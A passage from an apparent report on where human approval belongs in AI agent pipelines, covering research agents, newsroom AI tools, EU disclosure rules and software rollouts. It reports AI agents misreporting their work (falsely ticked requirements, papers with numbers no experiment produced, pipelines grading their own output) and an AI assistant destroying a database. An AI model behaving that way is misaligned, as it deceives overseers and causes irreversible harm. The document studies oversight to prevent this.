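None of these experiments directly measured the pressure to approve finished work. In the second and third Magentic-UI studies, participants lost nothing by judging an answer to be wrong. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, rejecting an answer took extra effort, because people then had to find the right one themselves. Outside the laboratory, rejection usually means more work too. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that redirecting an agent partway through did not get it back on track, so the developer had to stop it, rewrite the request and start again. Others said they had to review all the code again after each fix, because the agent might have changed other parts.

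People also lower their standards to match the result they get. In the first Magentic-UI study, one participant saw that the agent had found only five of six recipes and decided this was "probably good enough". Another noticed that the agent was not using an aquarium's official website and trusted it anyway.

Approving doubtful work can be sensible if rejecting it is expensive enough. Suppose an error in a report would cost $2,000 after release, and redoing the work would remove it. If a full rerun and second review cost $1,000, sending the report back is worthwhile only when the chance of an error is above 50%. If the agent can redo the doubtful section for $50, the threshold falls to 2.5%. Approving a report with a 30% chance of error is therefore reasonable in the first case but careless in the second. The cost of the original run is irrelevant because that money is already spent.

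Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers should not benefit from approval, and that organisations should drop targets that reward volume over scrutiny. They also recommend *pre-commitment*, in which people record their own view before seeing the AI's recommendation. When approval comes after the work is finished, a reviewer could write down the grounds for rejection before the run starts, while there is no finished work to lose.

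### What to show the reviewer

A reviewer of finished work needs the requirements and assumptions, the evidence for each claim, and an easy way to send work back. The table is a hypothetical review sheet for the aquarium question, based partly on the mistakes people missed.

| Requirement or assumption | Evidence on the sheet | What the reviewer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Current adult price | The aquarium's price page, open at the figure used | Compare the two figures |
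| Current youth price | Not found; the agent used an estimate | Supply the price or reject the estimate |
| Family lives outside Washington State | None; the agent assumed it | Switch to resident prices |
| All four visits are on weekdays | None; the agent assumed it | Choose other days |

The requirements should come from the plan the person approved, because an agent that writes them at the end can leave out one it failed to meet. Many assumptions arise only during the run, so the agent has to add those as it goes. A separate program or AI model should check the evidence before a requirement is marked as met, to avoid false ticks like those in the third Magentic-UI study. The sheet should also list requirements the agent failed to meet separately from those it could not check.

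Evidence here means the source itself. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) cites an experiment in which people were more likely to accept false claims when a language model had supplied supporting evidence. A link to the source may not be enough, because it can open a page without the filters the agent used. People using Zhang and colleagues' restored pages completed half of their correct reviews without opening another browser window. But the software that chose those pages found only 86% of the relevant ones, so reviewers still need access to the full record. For code, the evidence should include a test that would fail if the code did not meet the requirement, such as the test using the charge with an equal refund.

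The order of the sheet matters too. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes research in which people checked more when checking took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more obvious. The sheet can use both effects by starting with the claims that would do the most harm if wrong and putting each one beside its source.

A reviewer who sends work back should be able to correct one line and have the agent redo only what depends on it. Four of the 12 people in the first Magentic-UI study asked to return to a faulty step, change it and continue from there. The correction should change the plan or assumption itself, because correcting only the final figure, though quicker, leaves the false assumption in place for any other work that relied on it. The agent should return the new version with a list of everything that has changed since the last review, so that the reviewer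 can read the changes and check the conclusions that depend on them without reviewing the whole product again.

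## Research pipelines: approving the question, the experiment and the claims

Research agents can write a convincing paper about an experiment that didn't work. The missing scaling factor in the market dataset, for example, would have been easy to find in a trial of the detector but hard to find in a finished manuscript. A researcher therefore has to judge some of the work before the paper is written.

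### What a person can judge at each stage

AutoResearchClaw, a 23-stage pipeline by Liu and colleagues, mostly runs small machine-learning studies, from question to paper. The table groups its stages and lists useful questions for a researcher to ask at each.

| Stages | What the agents produce | What a person can judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2: question | A goal and a list of smaller questions | Is the answer worth having, and can the available equipment provide it? |
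| 3–6: literature | A shortlist of papers, with notes | Is an important paper missing? |
| 7–8: hypotheses | Two to four testable hypotheses | Has someone already tested this, and what result would count against it? |
| 9–11: design | A plan, code and time estimates | Is the comparison fair, and will it finish in time? |
| 12–13: experiment | Results and repaired code | Are the numbers plausible, and did a repair change what the experiment measures? |
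| 14–15: analysis | A verdict on each hypothesis, and a decision to continue, adjust or start again | Do the results support the verdict? |
| 16–19: writing | A draft, AI reviews and a revision | Does the paper claim more than the results show? |
| 20–23: release | A quality report, final files and a citation check | Would the researcher put their name to it? |

Software can do part of this checking. AutoResearchClaw looks up every reference in bibliographic databases and compares the numbers in the paper with a record of what the experiments produced. A person doesn't need to repeat that work, but still has to judge whether the question was worth asking and the comparison was fair. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of automated research, finds that literature searches, drafting and coding have been fairly easy to speed up with AI, while validating results, rejecting weak directions and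 taking responsibility for conclusions have been much harder to automate. This suggests that a person's time is best spent on the hypotheses, the analysis and the final claims.

The decision at stage 15 is easy to overlook. The default limits let the agents adjust an experiment up to ten times, so by the time writing starts, the experiment may have changed several times since a researcher approved its design at stage 9.

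### Seven ways to supervise the same pipeline

Liu and colleagues ran the full pipeline on ten topics, such as how best to tune a classifier, under seven levels of supervision. An AI judge scored each paper from 1 to 10, and a score of at least 5 counted as acceptance. Some runs were invalid, mostly because they stopped before producing a draft. The published acceptance rates leave these runs out, so the last column of the table gives accepted papers out of all ten topics.

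| Regime | Stages where a person steps in | Interventions | Valid runs | Mean quality | Published acceptance rate | Accepted out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoPilot | 5, 8, 9, 14, 17, 20 | 6 | 8 | 7.27 | 87.5% | 7 |
| Gate-Only | 5, 9, 20 | 3 | 10 | 5.03 | 50.0% | 5 |
| Step-by-Step | All 23 | 23 | 10 | 5.19 | 50.0% | 5 |
| Thorough | Eight phase boundaries | 8 | 7 | 4.86 | 42.9% | 3 |
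| Early only | 5, 8, 9 | 3 | 8 | 4.28 | 37.5% | 3 |
| Late only | 14, 17, 20 | 3 | 6 | 5.08 | 50.0% | 3 |
| Full-Auto | None | 0 | 8 | 4.03 | 25.0% | 2 |

Late-only and Gate-Only supervision have the same published rate of 50%, but across all ten topics Late-only produced three acceptable papers and Gate-Only produced five. CoPilot still comes first when all ten topics are counted, though its rate falls from 87.5% to 70%. If the quality scores also leave out invalid runs, counting those runs as zero would cut CoPilot's lead over Gate-Only from 2.2 points to 0.8.

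Three of the regimes used three interventions each. Spreading them over the run led to five accepted papers, while putting them all before or all after the experiment led to three. Adding approvals did not reliably help. Step-by-Step had 20 more interventions than Gate-Only but the same number of accepted papers, and Thorough had five more interventions but two fewer accepted papers.

### What early and late approval fixed

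The early interventions made studies feasible. For a topic on combining several models, the agents had planned to test all 240 combinations of the chosen settings, which is called a *factorial* experiment. The guidance reduced these to 60 and specified suitable statistical tests. Experiments are normally limited to five to ten minutes. Even at ten minutes, the original plan allowed 2.5 seconds per combination, while the smaller one allowed ten.

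A feasible design did not guarantee a good paper. Runs supervised only in the early stages averaged 4.28, barely above the 4.03 for unattended runs. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the writing, because nobody checked later whether the paper's claims went beyond its results.

The late interventions checked whether those claims matched the measurements and whether the paper described its scope accurately. But they came too late to fix an experiment that had produced no usable results. Of the 13 invalid runs across all regimes, 11 stopped at stage 17, where the system does not draft a paper without such results. The causes included missing software packages, datasets that would not load and designs too large for the time available. A person can prevent the oversized designs at the design stage, and an automatic check before the experiment could find the package and dataset problems.

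Topic T10 shows how a run can succeed technically and still fail as research. The task was to compare methods of *cross-validation*, in which a researcher repeatedly sets aside part of the data to test a model trained on the rest. In the unattended run, all eight methods had exactly zero bias and zero variance, so there was nothing to compare. The system's checks flagged the identical results, but the run continued and produced a complete paper, which scored 4. The paper passed the check on numbers because the zeros were genuine measurements.

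Under CoPilot, the agents had guidance to confirm that the methods gave different results, that the slowest would finish in time, and that the paper reported only what was in the logs. The new experiment found differences among nine methods. The paper, which scored 8, presented these differences as exploratory and stated its limitations.

Software had already flagged the eight identical results, so no one needed to watch the run to catch them. If that warning had stopped the run, the empty paper would not have been written, and a person could have decided how to change the experiment. When a pipeline already produces warnings like this, making them stop the run is probably a better first step than adding a scheduled gate.

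### Why the ranking is uncertain

The interventions in this comparison were prepared in advance and inserted at the chosen stages, with no live researcher taking part. The appendix calls them "scripted expert interventions". Real reviewers get tired and skip pages, so the results don't measure how well a person would do at the same gates. Step-by-Step would probably look worse with a real reviewer, who would have to make 23 decisions per paper.

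The script also contained advice, which in T10 described the fault that had ruined the unattended run. A researcher reviewing the design would have had to foresee that fault.

The Step-by-Step result is puzzling for the same reason. Step-by-Step covers all six CoPilot stages, and Liu and colleagues write that every regime received the same input at the stages it covered. Yet the Step-by-Step papers scored about two points lower. Liu and colleagues suggest that approvals at unimportant stages add noise, but it isn't clear how a bare approval would make a paper worse. The appendix describes the Step-by-Step interventions as mostly approvals, so its agents may have received less advice in practice. The difference could also be chance.

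Ten topics are too few to rule out chance. If two regimes were equally good, a gap at least as large as five accepted papers against three would appear about 65% of the time. Even the gap between CoPilot's seven and Full-Auto's two would appear about 7% of the time. Chance may also explain differences in the number of valid runs. Late-only supervision had fewer valid runs than no supervision, which is hard to explain as an effect of reviewing claims. Gate-Only had two more valid runs than early-only supervision, but the only gate it added was at stage 20, after most invalid runs had stopped.

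The judge can also accept papers that contain invented numbers. In a separate test of unattended runs, Liu and colleagues switched off the check on numbers. Accepted papers rose from three out of ten to five, and three of those five contained values that no experiment had produced. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a paper is sound. In the T10 case, the published score also comes from stage 20, the pipeline's own quality gate, so the system may have graded its own work.

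It is unclear even how much supervision CoPilot involved. The paper's text gives 19 interventions for CoPilot and 29 for Step-by-Step, but its summary table gives 6 and 23. The 13 extra CoPilot interventions may be pauses triggered by uncertainty. If 19 is correct, CoPilot requires far more from a researcher than six gates would.

A larger test found a smaller benefit. On 25 topics, with scoring limited to the code, the experiment and the analysis, CoPilot scored 0.648 out of 1 and unattended runs scored 0.596. Most of the gain came from the analysis. The score for running the code rose only from 0.562 to 0.578.

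Rerunning the pipeline is an alternative to supervising it when each run costs about $3 to $15 in model use, less than an hour of most researchers' time. Taking the best of three unattended runs gave a finished paper on all ten topics and a mean score of 5.62, compared with 5.03 for Gate-Only. But only three of those papers reached the acceptance score, so rerunning did not clearly replace a person's judgement.

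The main reason to combine early and late approval is that they address different problems, and these scores are weaker support. Reviewing the claims can't supply missing data, and agents can still overstate the results after a person has approved the design. For a small computational study, one approval for the hypotheses and design and another for the claims would address both problems.

Earlier work was more favourable to frequent human involvement. Agent Laboratory's co-pilot mode lets a person review each subtask, and according to Liu and colleagues, the 2025 paper reported that human participation at every stage improved quality. That finding doesn't necessarily conflict with the Step-by-Step result, because a person who sends work back with notes contributes more than a scripted approval does.

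### Gates around expensive experiments

Approving the design matters more when an experiment uses a lot of computing time. Gao, Sunkara and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking*, describe a system at Meta in which an agent looks for ways to improve the models that rank adverts. A single attempt takes an engineer days to weeks by hand. An engineer reviews the agent's work at four points:

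1. After the agent proposes hypotheses, the engineer approves one or substitutes another.
2. After the agent plans the experiments, the engineer confirms which ones to run and how much computing time they get.
3. After the experiments, the engineer confirms the results and the statistics before the agent writes a proposal.
4. After the agent writes the proposal, the engineer revises it and sends it through the company's usual review.

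The engineer can also ask for changes or end the session at any of these points. This design has a gate at every stage boundary, but it is closer to Gate-Only than to Step-by-Step because the stages are long. The work between the second and third gates can take many hours, as the agent changes the code, tests it, runs a short trial, starts the full training job and deals with failures.

In their list of failures, Gao and colleagues credit automatic checks with catching calls to functions that don't exist. They also write that the gates catch an invented code change before training starts, but none of the four gates is at that point. Leaving the check for nonexistent functions to software makes sense, since a program can do it more reliably than an engineer reading the code.

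The reported failures suggest what to check at the third gate. The agent sometimes promoted a change after a single training run, even though results vary from run to run. Automatically repeating runs when the variation was high reduced the problem, but an engineer should still ask how many runs support a result. Sometimes the production model also changed while the agent was working, and the improvement disappeared. An approval based on an older production model may therefore need renewing before anyone acts on it.

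Gao and colleagues report that engineers completed several times as many attempts with the system, and that its proposals passed review more often, but they don't give absolute figures for either. The results are evidence that a team can keep four gates and still work much faster. They don't show that all four are necessary, because the study didn't test the system with fewer gates.

### Experiments with physical hazards

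Both systems experiment only on computers. AutoResearchClaw runs its code in an isolated container and disconnects it from the network during the experiment, so a mistake normally wastes only computing time. A laboratory robot can start a fire, release something toxic or use up an irreplaceable sample. *AutoResearch AI* lists physical experimentation and slow results among the reasons agents in chemistry, biology and medicine still work less independently.

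A pipeline with such hazards needs an extra gate immediately before the first physical action. Approval of the design comes too early, because the exact instructions for the equipment may not exist yet. The approver should see those instructions, including the substances, amounts, temperatures and plans for waste. The approver should also be qualified to judge the danger, and may not be the scientist who chose the hypothesis. If obtaining a material is itself dangerous, as with a pathogen, the gate has to come before the order.

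Automatic repair makes this harder. Letting agents adjust a failed experiment ten times is harmless and often useful in a software container, but in a laboratory each adjustment is a new physical action. Suppose a person approves heating ethanol in a closed vessel to 60°C, and the agents respond to a weak result by raising the temperature to 90°C. Ethanol boils at 78°C, so the pressure in the vessel could become dangerous. The approval should cover a stated range, such as up to 65°C, and any change outside it should go back to the same person. A cut-off built into the heater should also enforce the limit, to guard against reviewer mistakes and software errors.

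### Submission as the release gate

For a computational study, submission is usually the first step that affects anyone outside the team. The person who approves it should look at the final files. AutoResearchClaw's last scheduled gate is at stage 20, before the system exports the paper at stage 22 and checks the citations at stage 23. Liu and colleagues audited 20 exported papers and found the abstract in the wrong place in all of them and image captions formatted as section headings in 17. Some of the papers came from Step-by-Step runs, in which a script approved every stage, so those approvals hadn't prevented the defects either.

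In a much larger example, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model on 6 October 2026, with results on 372 open problems. It withdrew three the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer add in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that 14 others needed repairs, which they consider normal in advanced mathematics.

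Within four days, 2.4% of the manuscripts were withdrawn or repaired. This small share counts only errors found by then. One mistake led to the withdrawal of three papers, so a reviewer with limited time should start with the results that other papers depend on.

Many of the results came with proofs in Lean, the proof checker. Leech and colleagues put the share with complete formal proofs at 42%, and the Xena Project later gave a figure of about 45% of the papers. Lean would reject an argument with a fatal sign error, so the withdrawn manuscripts presumably had no complete formal proof. As of 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

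Checking the rest by hand would take years. If a specialist needed two working days per paper, reading all 722 would take about 1,440 working days, or around six years. If Lean checked 45% of them, almost 400 would remain. By comparison, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computing used per result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro use.

OpenAI relied partly on review after release. It published procedures for revising the papers and promised more formal proofs as they became available. It also warned in its notes that results without formal proofs might contain errors (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*). This policy is reasonable for mathematics, where a wrong paper seldom does immediate harm and a team can withdraw it. But it leaves much of the checking to readers, who need to know which papers nobody has checked yet.

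OpenAI has also used a stricter release gate. It delayed another release until the Lean proof was complete, according to a statement from a group that advises the company on such releases. In late October, theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted the statement on a social network for mathematicians. The group argued that, with the proof finished, there was no scientific reason to wait longer. Waiting for a formal proof protects readers from errors but delays their access to correct results.

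Sites that host papers also do some of the checking. arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, up from 20,569 two years earlier. The September papers led to almost 9,000 support requests, more than one for every five submissions. On 1 October, arXiv began limiting each person to two submissions a month. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation.

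The cap did not reduce submissions in its first month. arXiv received about 42,000 papers in October, up 4%, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was slightly faster than the average monthly growth over the previous two years. One possible reason is that the limit applies to the person who submits a paper, not to every author. The blogger telescoper (2026) expects large teams to take turns submitting.

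Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap lets volunteer moderators' time determine how much science enters the record. The criticism is fair, because the cap treats a careful researcher's third paper in a month the same as a careless one's. But rejected papers also count towards the cap, which gives teams a reason to check their work before submitting it.

When agents can write papers faster than people can check them, a research team has to decide which studies to review. If a careful review takes five hours and the team can spare ten hours a month, it can responsibly submit two papers a month, however many its agents write. It is better to choose those studies before the experiments than to pick the most impressive results afterwards. Suppose agents run 20 studies of effects that don't exist, using the usual 5% significance threshold. There is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to find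 an effect, and a reviewer who sees only that paper can't know about the other 19. The person approving a submission should therefore see how many studies the pipeline ran and why the team chose this one.

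## Publishing pipelines: approving the template, the draft or the release

A news story loses much of its value within hours, so it can't wait weeks for a careful reading as a research paper can. A publisher that uses AI therefore has to decide whether a person approves the rules that generate its stories, each story before it appears, or only the launch of the product that writes them. The choice matters because a mistake is easier to stop before publication than to undo afterward.

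### What a correction cannot reach

An editor can change a web page in minutes, but most people who have already read it won't come back. Suppose an article will eventually have 10,000 readers, and every three hours half of the remaining readers arrive. If the editor corrects an error six hours after publication, 7,500 people will have read the wrong version, compared with about 2,100 if the editor corrects it after one hour.

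Copies spread the error further. News agencies send stories to other publishers, some of whom may miss the correction, and the old wording remains in newsletters, screenshots and search results. As with emails, whether a correction is enough depends on the content. It may be enough for a wrong closing time at a museum, but not for a false accusation of a crime.

### One approval for thousands of stories

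The Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, began automating its reports on company earnings in July 2014. It used software from Automated Insights and financial data from Zacks Investment Research. People wrote the sentence patterns and the rules for choosing between them, such as using one wording when profits were above analysts' forecasts and another when they were below. The software filled in the names and numbers.

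At first, journalists checked every story and reported errors so the developers could improve the rules. In October 2014, AP began sending the stories out without checking each one. Its output rose from about 300 earnings stories a quarter to about 3,000. Checking them all at ten minutes each would have taken about 500 hours a quarter, mostly spent rereading sentence patterns that editors had already approved.

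Approving a template once works badly when something happens that its writers didn't foresee. In July 2015, AP's automated story on Netflix reported that the share price had fallen 71% since the start of the year, when it had more than doubled. Netflix had just split each share into seven, and the software compared the post-split price with the pre-split one. A doubled price divided by seven is 2/7 of the original, which looks like a 71% fall.

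A journalist who followed Netflix would probably have noticed the error. But adding a rule for share splits can prevent it in every later story, whereas correcting a reporter's mistake fixes one article. A publisher can also limit what the single approval covers. If the software held back any story in which a share price had moved by more than 50%, an editor would have checked the Netflix story before publication and had few others to review.

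Template approval is much weaker when a language model writes the text. AP's editors could read every sentence pattern in advance, but an editor who approves a prompt has not seen the sentences the model will write from it. The closest equivalent to AP's method is to have ordinary software insert the facts into fixed sentences. If the model writes freely, someone has to read either every item or enough trial output to estimate how often the model makes mistakes.

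### Politico: text that no editor approved

Politico, a US political news company, used two AI tools that published text without an editor approving each item. Live Summaries covered the 2024 Democratic National Convention and vice-presidential debate on Politico's homepage. Report-Builder, developed with Capitol AI, wrote policy reports of about 500 words for Politico's professional subscribers.

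PEN Guild, the union representing Politico's journalists, began filing grievances in August 2024. Its contract required Politico to give 60 days' notice and negotiate before introducing AI tools that would materially affect people's jobs. It also required that AI used in newsgathering have human oversight and comply with Politico's ethical standards.

An arbitrator ruled for the union on 26 November 2025. According to PEN Guild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), the arbitrator found that Politico had published Live Summaries without human editing and had not corrected their factual errors. Report-Builder's reports had no editorial review and contained "glaring errors". Politico had also failed to give notice or negotiate over either tool.

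Some of the errors were basic. Before the hearing, PEN Guild said that one report treated Roe v. Wade, the abortion ruling that the Supreme Court overturned in 2022, as current law. Staff also complained about a report on lobbying by a fictional guild of basket weavers, according to Semafor's *Politico’s AI tool spits out made-up slop, union says*.

Politico argued that its editorial standards didn't apply to Report-Builder. According to Roush (2025), in *Politico editors say AI tests shouldn't be held to editorial standards*, deputy editor-in-chief Joe Schatz testified that the tool sat "outside the newsroom" because product and engineering staff had built it and editorial staff did not review its output. When asked about some of the faulty reports, he agreed that they were not fit to publish as articles.

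That argument is circular because it uses the lack of review to show that no review was needed. Subscribers had good reason to expect Politico's usual standards, since the reports carried its brand and cited its journalists' work. This also weakens a better defence, that people expect less from an instant report they request from a tool than from an article.

MediaPost describes the tool behind Live Summaries as subject to editorial control, but so fast that editors could barely keep up. That description and the arbitrator's finding could both be true if editors could change a summary only after it was published, which would make their work a post-release review. Requiring approval before publication would have meant slowing the tool down. If an editor needs three minutes per update and the software writes 60 an hour, the editor can approve only 20, and the queue grows by 40 every hour.

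Software could have caught some of the errors. A search for phrases that Politico's style guide bars would have found "criminal migrants" in one summary. The same summary credited political actions to the wrong people, which is much harder to detect automatically. According to Talking Biz News, the union alleged that Politico removed these errors quietly instead of following its normal corrections procedure. If a publisher removes an error without a note, people who have already read it remain misinformed.

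Politico's chief executive and editor-in-chief said in a statement that they respected the decision (Ponsford, *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’*, 2025). After months of negotiation, the company agreed to shut down Report-Builder and not to revive Live Summaries, according to PEN Guild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools* (2026).

The case is strong evidence that these two tools made serious errors, but it doesn't show how often. The arbitrator was interpreting one contract, so the ruling doesn't bind other publishers. The detailed account comes from the side that won. The arbitrator also limited the criticism to AI "as used in these instances". The same tools might have been acceptable if an editor had read each item, although subscribers would then have had to wait for their reports.

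### The Washington Post: a test without a veto

The Washington Post checked its AI podcast product before launching it in its mobile app in December 2025. Each user chose topics, a length and AI hosts, and the software wrote and voiced a personalised episode.

*‘Iterate through’* (Tani, 2025) reports that staff judged between 68% and 84% of scripts unpublishable in each of three rounds of internal tests. The internal review concluded that further small changes to the prompts were unlikely to improve results much. The product team still recommended a release, with a label warning users about errors, and planned to work on the remaining problems afterwards.

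Staff found invented and misattributed quotations in the Washington Post's AI-generated podcasts within 48 hours of their launch, according to Tani's *Washington Post’s AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes* (2025). Some episodes also presented a source's opinion as the newspaper's own position.

The failure rates probably overstate the share of scripts with serious errors, because testers had instructions to fail a script when in doubt. But even if half of the failures in the best round came from caution, 34% of scripts would still be unfit to publish. At that rate, if errors were equally likely in every episode, someone who listened to one a day would have a 95% chance of hearing an unfit episode within a week.

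The Post defended the launch as a normal beta test, in which a company releases an unfinished product to learn from its users. It planned to keep publishing the podcasts despite the criticism, according to TheWrap's *Washington Post Stands Behind AI Podcast Plan Despite Staff Outcry*. Beta testing is a reasonable way to improve a confusing menu or an unnatural voice, but a poor way to deal with invented quotations, because listeners usually can't recognise them and the people misquoted never agreed to take part in a test.

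The Post went ahead with the release despite a bad test result, so the test was a checkpoint but not a gate. A publisher can avoid this by setting a pass mark before anyone sees the results and having someone who is responsible for accuracy decide whether to release. The pass mark might be no invented quotations in 300 scripts. A product with invented quotations in 1% of its scripts would rarely pass.

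Editors could not realistically read every episode, because each listener could get a different one. They could instead approve one short segment for each news story and let the software choose and arrange the segments. If each segment took ten minutes to edit, 100 segments a day would take about 17 hours, regardless of how many people listened to the podcast. The product would be less flexible, but an editor would have checked every quotation in it.

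### What European law counts as review

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act has required publishers with readers in the European Union to disclose that AI generated or altered a text if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. They are exempt if the text has had human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. This exemption gives them a legal reason to decide which items a person reads.

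Guidelines from the European Commission (2026), issued on 20 July, define public interest broadly to include politics, public health, consumer safety and many economic or scientific developments. They cover an AI summary of an article about a town council's decision, even if a person wrote the article, but not novels or most advertising text. The rule probably wouldn't apply to the 2014 version of AP's earnings software either, because the Act's definition of AI is not meant to cover programs that only follow rules written by people.

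The guidelines describe human review as a deliberate examination of the substance by someone who knows the subject, including at least fact-checking. Editorial control means that a responsible editor uses the power to approve, change or reject the text based on its substance. Checking the spelling, approving the text at a glance or having an editorial policy is not enough. The table applies these rules to five cases, the first four based on the Commission's examples.

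| Text on a matter of public interest | Human check | Must the publisher label it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI summary of a newspaper article | The editor-in-chief controls the content, and the publisher takes responsibility | No |
| AI-written public safety warning | An official approves it before release, and the agency takes responsibility | No |
| AI-written article that another AI system has edited | An editor checks only the grammar | Yes |
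| Self-published AI book on climate change | None | Yes |
| Article that AI substantially rewrites after approval | An editor checked the earlier version | Yes |

Many publishers use AI to write headlines, shorten text or adapt it for social media after an editor has approved the article. Any substantive change made this way cancels the exception, so the editor has to review the text after the last such change. The publishing system can enforce this by storing the approved text and blocking any other version until the editor approves it.

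The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the guidelines are not binding. But national authorities will use them as their main reference, according to *EU AI Act* (2026) by Faegre Drinker, another law firm. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Whether the rule applies to a text depends on its publication date, so a publisher can't avoid it by posting articles that AI wrote before August.

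In June, the European Commission (2026) published a voluntary Code of Practice that sets out what records to keep. News organisations that already follow recognised editorial standards can rely on their existing procedures. Other signatories need a policy that identifies who holds editorial responsibility and describes the measures and staff assigned to review, but they don't have to record each review.

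This keeps paperwork down, but it makes it hard to tell whether anyone read a particular article. The staffing description may be more informative. If a publisher lists one full-time reviewer for 200 articles a day, that person has at most 2.4 minutes for each in an eight-hour day, too little for serious fact-checking. To be able to answer complaints, a publisher should record who read each article, which version they read and which sources they checked.

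The European Commission (2026) lists 219 organisations that had signed the section of the code covering publishers by 18 November 2026, including the Lithuanian news sites Delfi and 15min. Signing gives organisations a recognised way to demonstrate compliance, but authorities can still investigate what they do in practice.

A publisher can also comply with Article 50(4) by putting a label near the headline instead of reviewing the article, and this holds even if the article is wrong. According to the code, the label describes the text's origin, not its trustworthiness. It therefore does little for someone the article misquotes, and a publisher still needs its own reasons for deciding what to review.

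New York's proposed FAIR News Act would remove the choice between labelling and review. As introduced in early 2026, the bill would require news organisations to label news substantially written by generative AI and to have an employee with editorial control review it before publication. It will lapse at the end of 2026 unless it passes. Requiring both would protect readers better if the review is careful, but editors would also have to spend time on routine items that seldom contain errors.

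### Reviewing 200 items a day

Suppose an AI pipeline writes 200 short items a day, and an editor needs ten minutes to check one against its sources. The publisher could review all of them, a random 10%, or only those that name a person or make a claim the software did not copy directly from a trusted database. Selecting every item that makes a factual claim would be less useful, because that would include nearly all news, even weather reports.

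Suppose this rule selects 80 items, eight of which contain an error. The other 120 are mostly sports results, listings and market prices, and two of them contain an error. If editors catch 80% of the errors in what they read before publication, the daily averages are as follows.

| | Full review | Random 10% | Selected items only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items read | 200 | 20 | 80 |
| Editing time | 33.3 hours | 3.3 hours | 13.3 hours |
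| Errors caught | 8.0 | 0.8 | 6.4 |
| Errors published | 2.0 | 9.2 | 3.6 |

Selective review catches 80% as many errors as full review in 40% of the time. The random sample catches as many errors per hour as full review but covers so few items that most errors get through.

The choice between full and selective review depends on what an error costs. If an editor's time costs $60 an hour, each review costs $10. By the earlier formula for a single gate, reviewing the selected items is worthwhile if an error costs more than $125 on average, and reviewing the others is worthwhile only if it costs more than $750. Selective review is therefore cheapest when an error costs between these two amounts. An item that accuses someone of a crime needs review in any case, because one such error could cost far more.

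A detection rate of 80% may be optimistic, since people fixed only 39% of the silent defects in the coding experiment described earlier. At that rate, full review would leave 6.1 errors a day and selective review 6.9, so 20 extra hours of editing would prevent less than one error. Giving editors better access to the sources would probably do more good than giving them more items to read.

Many publishers will have a fixed number of editors. Two editors with 13.3 hours between them could read the 80 selected items properly or spend four minutes on each of all 200. The quicker reading would have to catch 64% of errors to match selective review. It might also be too superficial to count as human review under the European guidelines.

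Selective review depends on a reliable filter. If the filter missed one in ten of the items it should select, published errors would rise from 3.6 to about 4.2 a day. The model that writes the items shouldn't decide which ones need review, because it may fail to flag claims it has made up. A separate program can search for names, quotation marks and numbers that don't appear in the source data, and send doubtful cases to an editor.

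Random sampling is useful for finding faults that affect many items at once, such as AP's missing rule for share splits. If a faulty template spoiled 20 of the 200 items, a random sample of 20 would include at least one of them 89% of the time. If it spoiled only two, the chance would be 19%. The publisher has to hold back the remaining items until an editor has read the sample. Otherwise, the check can only help prevent the same fault in later batches.

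The editor can also check whether the filter still works by reading a small sample of the unselected items. Reading 12 of the 120 each day would take two hours and would normally turn up about one error every six days. If the error rate among unselected items rose to 10%, the editor would find about one error a day, and the publisher could widen the filter or pause the pipeline.

European publishers also have to consider the items no editor reads before publication. A storm warning may name no one and come straight from a weather database, but still concern a matter of public interest. If 50 of the 120 unselected items were like this, the publisher could label them or spend another 8.3 hours a day reviewing them. Labels would be reasonable for routine election results, but an editor should read a storm warning before it goes out because a wrong time or place could put people in danger.

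## Software and infrastructure pipelines: approving code, changes and rollout

A software team can release a new version of a program to 1% of its users and withdraw it automatically if something is wrong, which a publisher can't easily do with an article. Human approval therefore matters more for changes that the team can't undo, such as those that delete data or expose a password, than for changes it can.

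### One change, from ticket to live system

Suppose an online shop wants to let customers choose a delivery slot. An engineer files a ticket, and a coding agent designs the feature, changes the program, and proposes a new database table and an extra server. The table below shows the change at each of seven stages.

| Stage | What software can check or do | What needs a person |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Check that the plan lists the systems it affects | Decide whether customers may change a slot after paying |
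| Code | Find known security flaws and passwords left in the text | Judge whether the change goes beyond the ticket |
| Tests | Run the chosen cases and check that older features still work | Notice that no case has two customers booking the last slot at once |
| Peer review | Confirm that someone other than the author approved this exact version | Judge whether the change suits the rest of the system |
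| Infrastructure preview | Flag any deletion or wider permission | Decide whether the deletion is intentional |
| Staged rollout | Compare errors and delays with a limit | Choose what to measure and where to set the limit |
| Rollback | Reinstall the old version if errors pass the limit | Decide what to do if going back would lose orders |

Software is good at checks with a definite answer, but a person has to supply knowledge that isn't in the code. In *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026), David Loker of the code-review firm CodeRabbit describes an AI assistant that wrote valid-looking code based on false assumptions about the company's own system. Loker said the code might have passed a quick review but would have crashed the live database.

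Many teams describe their servers, networks and databases in text files, and a tool changes the real ones to match. The tool can first produce an infrastructure preview, which lists everything it will create, alter or delete, so a reviewer sees the consequences of the change as well as the code.

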